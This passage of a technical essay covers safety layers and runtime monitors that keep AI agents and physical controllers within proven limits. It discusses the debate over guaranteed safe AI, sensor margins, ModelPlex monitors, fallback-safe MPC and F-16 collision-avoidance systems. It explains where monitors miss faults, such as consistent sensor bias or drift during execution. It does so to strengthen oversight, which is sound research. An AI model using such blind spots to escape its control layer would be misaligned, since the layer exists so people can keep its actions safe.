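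The researchers studied three research prototypes and concentrated on the source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere. But the parts where they found bugs have close counterparts in a control layer. The Python program around Agenra's proved core, for example, does the same job as a shim layer. The code connecting the proved programs to their surroundings was only a few hundred lines long, so a small unproved part can undermine a large proved one. A layer for a robot also depends on sensors, brakes and the people nearby, which are harder to describe than a network or a disk.

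### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes using proofs for AI systems that act in the world at large. The proposal has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or a bound on the probability of harm.

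"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. A simulator learned from data that nobody can inspect is at level 1. Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully checked are at level 3, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics are at level 4.

The first argument for the approach is that an adversary may find a failure that testers missed. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a precedent for using theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but with a better theory of structures the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. An imperfect model can therefore be very useful, although a lower failure rate does not prove that a particular bridge will stand.

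Hatfield-Dodds replies that a world model only moves the problem, because the developer then has to convince people that the model matches reality closely enough, and no proof inside the model can show that. This is the critics' best argument. In the example of the cart with the false sensor, the layer's calculations are all correct and the cart still crosses the line. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong and why.

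Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that building a world model at least puts those beliefs in writing, where others can check them. On this view, if nobody can model the world well enough to guarantee a property, presumably nobody can guarantee it by another method either. This is a good reason to prefer explicit assumptions to hidden ones, but it does not show that a guarantee is possible, since there may be no method that can provide one.

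They also argue that an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans only if the world is predictable enough to model. But the defender's model has to cover every plan the attacker might choose, while the attacker needs to predict the consequences of only one successful plan.

#### Does the model have to be exact?

Martinez Suñe argues that the proposal does not depend on a failure rate of zero, because the specification may allow a small probability of harm. Some critics had taken the proposal as a promise that complex AI systems would never fail in the physical world. The calculation can also include uncertainty about the model. In a simple example by Dalrymple and colleagues, the model has a small chance of being wrong at each step, and the risk adds up as it does with a fallible judge. If that chance is 0.1%, a proof that covers 1,000 steps gives only a 37% chance of safety.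 Someone also has to justify the 0.1%, which is another claim about the world.

Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, adds that a model can be imprecise and still support a valid proof, as long as it includes everything that can really happen. For instance, a model may limit a temperature to below 50 degrees without predicting its value. For the cart, we could replace "the wheels turn at the commanded speed" with "the wheels turn at up to 1.1 times the commanded speed". A proof for this whole range also covers the faulty wheels.

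Allowing for model error makes the layer more cautious. If the wheels may turn ten times too fast, the layer has to lower its limit from 2h to 0.2h to satisfy the barrier condition. If the error has no upper bound, the only provably safe command is to stop. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in a similar way, by proving safety for every behaviour in a permitted set. If that set included everything people might do, a robot could be unable to move near them.

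In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. Another commenter asks how anyone could build one of human psychology. Neither comment proves that useful models are impossible. But the burden of proof is on those who propose the guarantee, and a model that permits no action would not meet it.

#### The DNA machine

Both sides use the example of a machine that synthesises DNA. An earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that such machines should work only with a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds takes this to mean a proof that the DNA is safe for humans, and says such a proof would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

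Ammann thinks a narrower proof would be enough. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could model how each of its proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, and check that no interaction lets the virus in. The check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable for a cautious rule. But the proof still needs a correct model of every interaction, and it covers only infection. A gene for a bacterial poison could pass, because the poison can harm people without a virus.

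Omohundro's answer, in another comment on Ammann's reply, is for a biosafety board to list the permitted sequences and for the machine to make only those. This avoids most of the biology because the layer no longer has to determine what is harmful, just as an email gate does not have to detect personal data if it blocks every address that is not on an approved list. This version is the most convincing, because a program can compare a sequence with a list exactly. The board can still make mistakes, the machine has to resist physical tampering, and a researcher who needs a new sequence has to wait for approval.

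Critics ask how a buyer can tell whether a machine is the one described in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication, which can tie a proof to a specified system if the hardware is trustworthy. This would help guard against a swapped program, but it would not show that a cart's distance sensor is accurate or that a car's brakes are new.

#### Where the two sides agree

Ammann accepts that the approach suits areas that are scientifically well understood, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and considers it unpromising for chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters cite well-understood, closed areas to show that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to show that it is important. The complaint is fair, although it does not count against proofs in the closed areas. How much of the risk lies in those areas remains in dispute.

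Young goes further than most critics in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing that specifying correct behaviour faces fundamental limits, not only practical ones. Part of the argument is that even simplified versions of the problem of having a system check the meaning of its own outputs are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. This does not rule out quick proofs for systems designed to be easy to check.

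Supporters also expect AI to do much of the work. Ammann noted that the success rate of AI systems on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. AI has since become far better at proving theorems, which makes verification easier. It helps less with the critics' main objection, because finding out whether a brake has worn requires measuring it.

Dalrymple also led Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said that a planned phase of machine-learning research was cancelled because general AI progress would probably soon supply many of the capabilities the phase was meant to develop. The programme had also planned to demonstrate quantitative guarantees for AI in real-world systems with physical parts, but in 2026 ARIA announced on its *Safeguarded AI*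 page that this part would focus mainly on cybersecurity instead. ARIA says the change fits the applications to the programme's new priorities, and the revised programme thesis still lists the control of physical systems as a possible use. For now, the programme's main applications are in software, where a model can match what it describes much more closely.

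## How can the gap between proof and machine be narrowed?

If the cart's distance sensor reads 0.1 m too far, the cart crosses its stand-off line even though the layer calculates correctly. To reduce this kind of gap, engineers can prove safety for imperfect sensors, check during operation whether the plant still fits the model, keep a fallback ready, and extend the proof to the program that actually runs. Each method replaces an assumption with another that is easier to check.

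### Margins

Suppose the sensor's error never exceeds 0.1 m in either direction. If the reading is r, the true distance h is at least r − 0.1, so the layer can replace the speed limit 2h with

$$v \le 2\,(r - 0.1)$$

This limit is never above 2h, so the real cart satisfies the barrier condition and the earlier proof applies to it. The effect is the same as moving the stand-off line 0.1 m further from the wall. Here is where the cart ends up if the agent always requests full speed:

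| Sensor | Without the margin | With the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 0.1 m short | 0.1 m before the line | 0.2 m before the line |
| Exact | At the line | 0.1 m before the line |
| Reads 0.1 m too far | 0.1 m past the line | At the line |
| Reads 0.15 m too far | 0.15 m past the line | 0.05 m past the line |
| Stuck at 1 m | Hits the wall | Hits the wall |

Between two walls 3 m apart, the original stand-offs leave 2 m of usable floor, and the margins can reduce that to 1.6 m. An error slightly above the bound causes only a small violation. But if the reading is stuck at 1 m, the layer allows 1.8 m/s at every step, and a cart that starts at h = 1 hits the wall during the ninth step.

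Margins can also cover delays. If readings are two steps old, the cart may have moved up to 0.4 m since the measurement. The layer could subtract 0.4 m from every reading, but the cart would then stop 0.4 m early. The layer could instead subtract only the distance that its last two commands should have covered, which is almost nothing once the cart is slow. This lets the cart stop closer to the intended point but assumes that the wheels turn as commanded.

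No real sensor satisfies the original assumption that readings are exact. Engineers can use a tape measure to test the new assumption that readings are off by at most 0.1 m, but the test doesn't show that this bound will still hold after someone bumps the sensor.

### Checking the model during operation

A stuck sensor is easy to detect, because the layer commanded 0.18 m of movement and the reading did not change. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) generalizes this kind of comparison by deriving a monitor from a model already proved safe. The monitor is a formula that a computer can evaluate at each step.

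Their example is a water tank whose level x must not exceed a maximum m. The controller chooses a flow f, which is negative when the tank drains, and at most ε seconds pass before it chooses again. The model allows any flow from −1 litre per second up to (m − x)/ε. Even if the highest allowed flow lasts the full ε seconds, the level only reaches m.

To derive the monitor, Mitsch and Platzer ask whether the model has at least one run that leads from the last measured state to the new one. The model contains choices, loops and differential equations, so a search for such a run could take too long during operation. A theorem prover therefore simplifies the question in advance until only arithmetic remains:

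$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m - x[k]}{\varepsilon}, \qquad x[k+1] = x[k] + f\,t, \qquad 0 \le t \le \varepsilon$$

Here t is the time since the last measurement, and a further condition rules out negative levels. If the measurements satisfy the formula, they are consistent with the model and the safety proof covers this step. The prover also proves that the formula is correct, which is useful because people easily get such formulas wrong. For example, a programmer might write t = 0 instead of 0 ≤ t ≤ ε because the model resets its clock at each step.

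Suppose the maximum is 10 litres, the tank holds 9.5, and the controller runs once a second. Mitsch and Platzer use three monitors:

- The **controller monitor** checks a proposal before the layer executes it. It rejects a flow of 0.8 litres per second, because the model allows at most 0.5.
- The **model monitor** checks the result. After one second at a flow of 0.4, the level should be 9.9 litres. If a faulty valve lets in 0.7 litres instead, the level is 10.2, which the model cannot explain.
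- The **prediction monitor** checks a proposal against a model that includes errors up to a stated size. If the valve may let in up to 0.2 litres per second too much, this monitor rejects any flow above 0.3.

In this example the model monitor raises the alarm only after the level has passed the maximum, because it compares measurements and can't detect a fault until the fault has had an effect. The prediction monitor prevents the violation if the fault is within its bound. This valve adds 0.3 litres, so even at the permitted flow of 0.3 the level would reach 10.1. Mitsch and Platzer therefore assume a bound on how far the plant can depart from the model, and point out that safety guarantees are impossible without one.

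The prediction monitor provides a margin, and the model monitor can test during operation whether that margin is large enough. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), this test is the main difference from a Simplex layer, which checks the controls but not whether the rest of the model still matches the real system.

The model monitor has to tolerate small differences because a real tank never matches the equation exactly, so it misses any fault smaller than that tolerance. It also misses faults that leave the measurements consistent with one another. If the cart's sensor always reads 0.1 m too far, the reading still falls by the distance the cart moves, so every step fits the model. The layer needs another source of information, such as a second sensor, to find this fault. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018)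 extends ModelPlex to systems whose full state the layer cannot observe.

Nathan Fulton and André Platzer applied these monitors to reinforcement learning. In their 2018 paper, while observations fit the model, the learner may try only actions that the proof allows. When observations stop fitting, the proof can't identify safe actions, so the learner tries to return to states that the model describes, with no guarantee of getting there safely. Their 2019 paper uses several candidate models, and the learner takes only actions that are safe under every model not yet ruled out by observations. For the car with possibly worn brakes, this means planning for a stopping distance of 33 metres instead of 25 until a measurement rules out the wear. The guarantee then requires at least one candidate to be correct, which is a weaker assumption than relying on a single model.

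### A recovery plan that doesn't need the camera

An alarm is useful only if a safe action is still available when it sounds. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) studies robots that use a neural network to estimate their position from camera images. If the weather changes and the network fails, a delivery drone could land immediately, but there might be a busy road below.

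MPC stands for model predictive control. At each step, the controller plans several steps ahead, executes the first action and then plans again. Sinha and colleagues make it compute two plans at once:

- The normal plan carries out the task using the position estimates from the camera.
- The fallback plan uses only the other sensors. It has to respect all limits for every permitted disturbance and position error, and it has to end in a recovery set, where the robot can stay safe without the camera. For the drone, this could be the ground beside the road.

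Both plans must begin with the same action. Executing it completes the first step of the fallback plan, so the robot can follow the rest if the alarm sounds. If there is no alarm, the robot can form a valid new fallback plan by extending the rest of the old one by one step inside the recovery set. By induction, the robot always has a fallback plan.

In a simulation, this made the drone slow down on the near side of a road and cross only when it had found a plan that could reach the far side. A controller that looked for a fallback only after the camera failed had to land the drone on the road.

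The proof assumes that the other sensors stay accurate, that disturbances stay within their bound, and that the alarm sounds no later than the first excessive position error. The drone simulations used a perfect alarm. Sinha and colleagues use conformal calibration for a real one, as Ray did for judges of tool calls. Both rely on new failures resembling the recorded ones. Limiting the chance of a missed failure to 1% requires at least 100 recorded camera failures.

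The researchers tested the whole system on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. The network had learned from 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, but the tests included rain, snow and darkness. They used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing. With the permitted miss rate set to 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. It would have done so in over 80% of the runs where it braked to a stop if it had not braked.

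With this method, the safety proof no longer requires the camera system to work in all weather. It relies on the alarm and on simpler sensors, which engineers can test more easily. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on the alarm. It describes a control layer for simulated robots that checks actions in advance, monitors their execution and starts a recovery when something goes wrong. The paper reports a proof that the layer mediates every action, but this did not ensure that the layer detected when a permitted action had become unsafe. In 1,000 randomised trials, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions but detected only 61.3% of violations that arose during execution. When conditions drifted, unsafe execution continued in 22.2% of cases, down from 100%.

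### Proofs about the running program

A correct monitor formula can still be implemented incorrectly. In their study of verified distributed systems, Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs in the unproved code around the proved part. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) reduces this risk by extending the proof from the model of the plant and controller to the controller's executable code. It uses three theorem provers and checks the logic of one with another, so that users have to trust less software.

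The remaining assumption is that the physical environment behaves as modelled, and proved monitors check this during operation. Bohrer and colleagues ran the resulting program on ordinary robot hardware. *From Timed Automata to Go* similarly generates code from verified models that specify timing and adds runtime monitors, particularly for systems that also contain older, unverified software.

A proof about code cannot show that the machine is in good condition, so engineers also have to test the hardware.

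### A flight test that found a wrong assumption

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a barrier-function layer on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, the pilots tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The altitude floor was 18,700 feet, so an aircraft that went through it would still have been far above the ground.

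The layer repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and calculates the smallest safety margin h along the way. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,h)}$$

Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot is in control. At the limit, λ is 1 and the backup takes over completely. The constant β determines how early the layer starts to intervene.

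The aircraft stayed within its altitude and position limits but exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g. The layer had capped the command at 4 g because, in the model, the actual g-force approaches the commanded value gradually and never overshoots it, but on the real aircraft it did. Singletary and colleagues say in their introduction that the layer satisfied the limits in all tests, which is not quite true of this test.

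The overshoot was the most informative result of the test because it contradicted an assumption about the aircraft. Singletary and colleagues suggest either using a more detailed model or adding a margin. If the overshoot never exceeded 0.3 g, for example, a cap of 3.7 g would be enough. The flights can help engineers choose the margin, but only for the speeds and manoeuvres the pilots flew.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

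The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has been in service on US Air Force F-16s since late 2014. It has the structure of a Simplex layer, with the pilot as the unverified agent. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, the system predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g. If this path intersects a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer, the system performs the manoeuvre and stops as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

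The buffer has to be large enough to cover errors in the map, the navigation and the predicted path, but pilots will not accept early interventions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that an intervention counts as justified only if waiting another 1.5 seconds would have been too late. During development, one pilot said that a single false intervention would probably make pilots switch the system off, so an excessive margin could leave them with no protection.

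In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds, so on average it lost more than 1,300 feet every 1.5 seconds. Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

*Auto GCAS*, an undated page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Popular Science describes two cases in which the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery, though the Air Force Safety Center still credits the system with saving their lives. These saves are strong evidence that Auto GCAS works in real emergencies, but they don't give a success rate because they leave out the crashes it failed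 to prevent.

The research laboratory says that 75% of F-16 fatalities occur when a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. Even if that is right, about a quarter of fatalities would remain. The system also does not act in several situations:

- during landing or aerial refuelling
- when the aircraft is too slow, or its nose is too high relative to its direction of travel, for the manoeuvre to work
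- when a subsystem that it depends on has failed
- when the pilot has switched it off

The pilot can also interrupt a recovery. The designers ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions. This makes sense for a system that can take control of an aircraft close to the ground, since a false alarm during landing could itself cause a crash.

### What the aviation standard asks for

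ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) sets out how to build such a layer, mainly for uncrewed aircraft. It uses ground-collision avoidance as a worked example. The agent can be any component that has not gone through the usual aviation safety process, including a neural network. The designer has to surround it with an input manager that checks data, a safety monitor, at least one recovery function, and a switch that selects who controls the aircraft.

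The standard requires the designer to

- define the bounds that keep the aircraft safe, and an earlier threshold at which recovery starts
- measure and account for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery
- check incoming data for consistency
- make sure that a recovery command is available as soon as the monitor selects it
- detect and handle failures of the layer's own components
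- work out where the layer can protect the aircraft, and use it only there.

The region in the last requirement is called the coverage. If the recovery functions work in the regions $R_1, R_2, \ldots$ and the monitors can detect trouble in $M_1, M_2, \ldots$, the coverage is

$$(R_1 \cup R_2 \cup \cdots) \cap (M_1 \cup M_2 \cup \cdots)$$

The formula requires at least one working recovery function and at least one working monitor at every point in the coverage. Taken literally, this is too weak, because a point counts as covered if a monitor there can detect excessive speed, even if nothing there can detect a loss of height. The separate requirement that the monitor detect any behaviour about to make the aircraft unsafe has to rule out such cases.

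ASTM recommends safety margins and an acceptable false-alarm rate but does not require them. The standard also excludes the integration of hardware and software and anything that happens outside the coverage, so the designer has to show separately that the aircraft stays inside it. Auto GCAS handles one edge of its coverage by warning the pilot when the aircraft is too slow for the recovery manoeuvre. An aircraft without a pilot needs another way to stay above that speed, such as a second layer that enforces a minimum speed.
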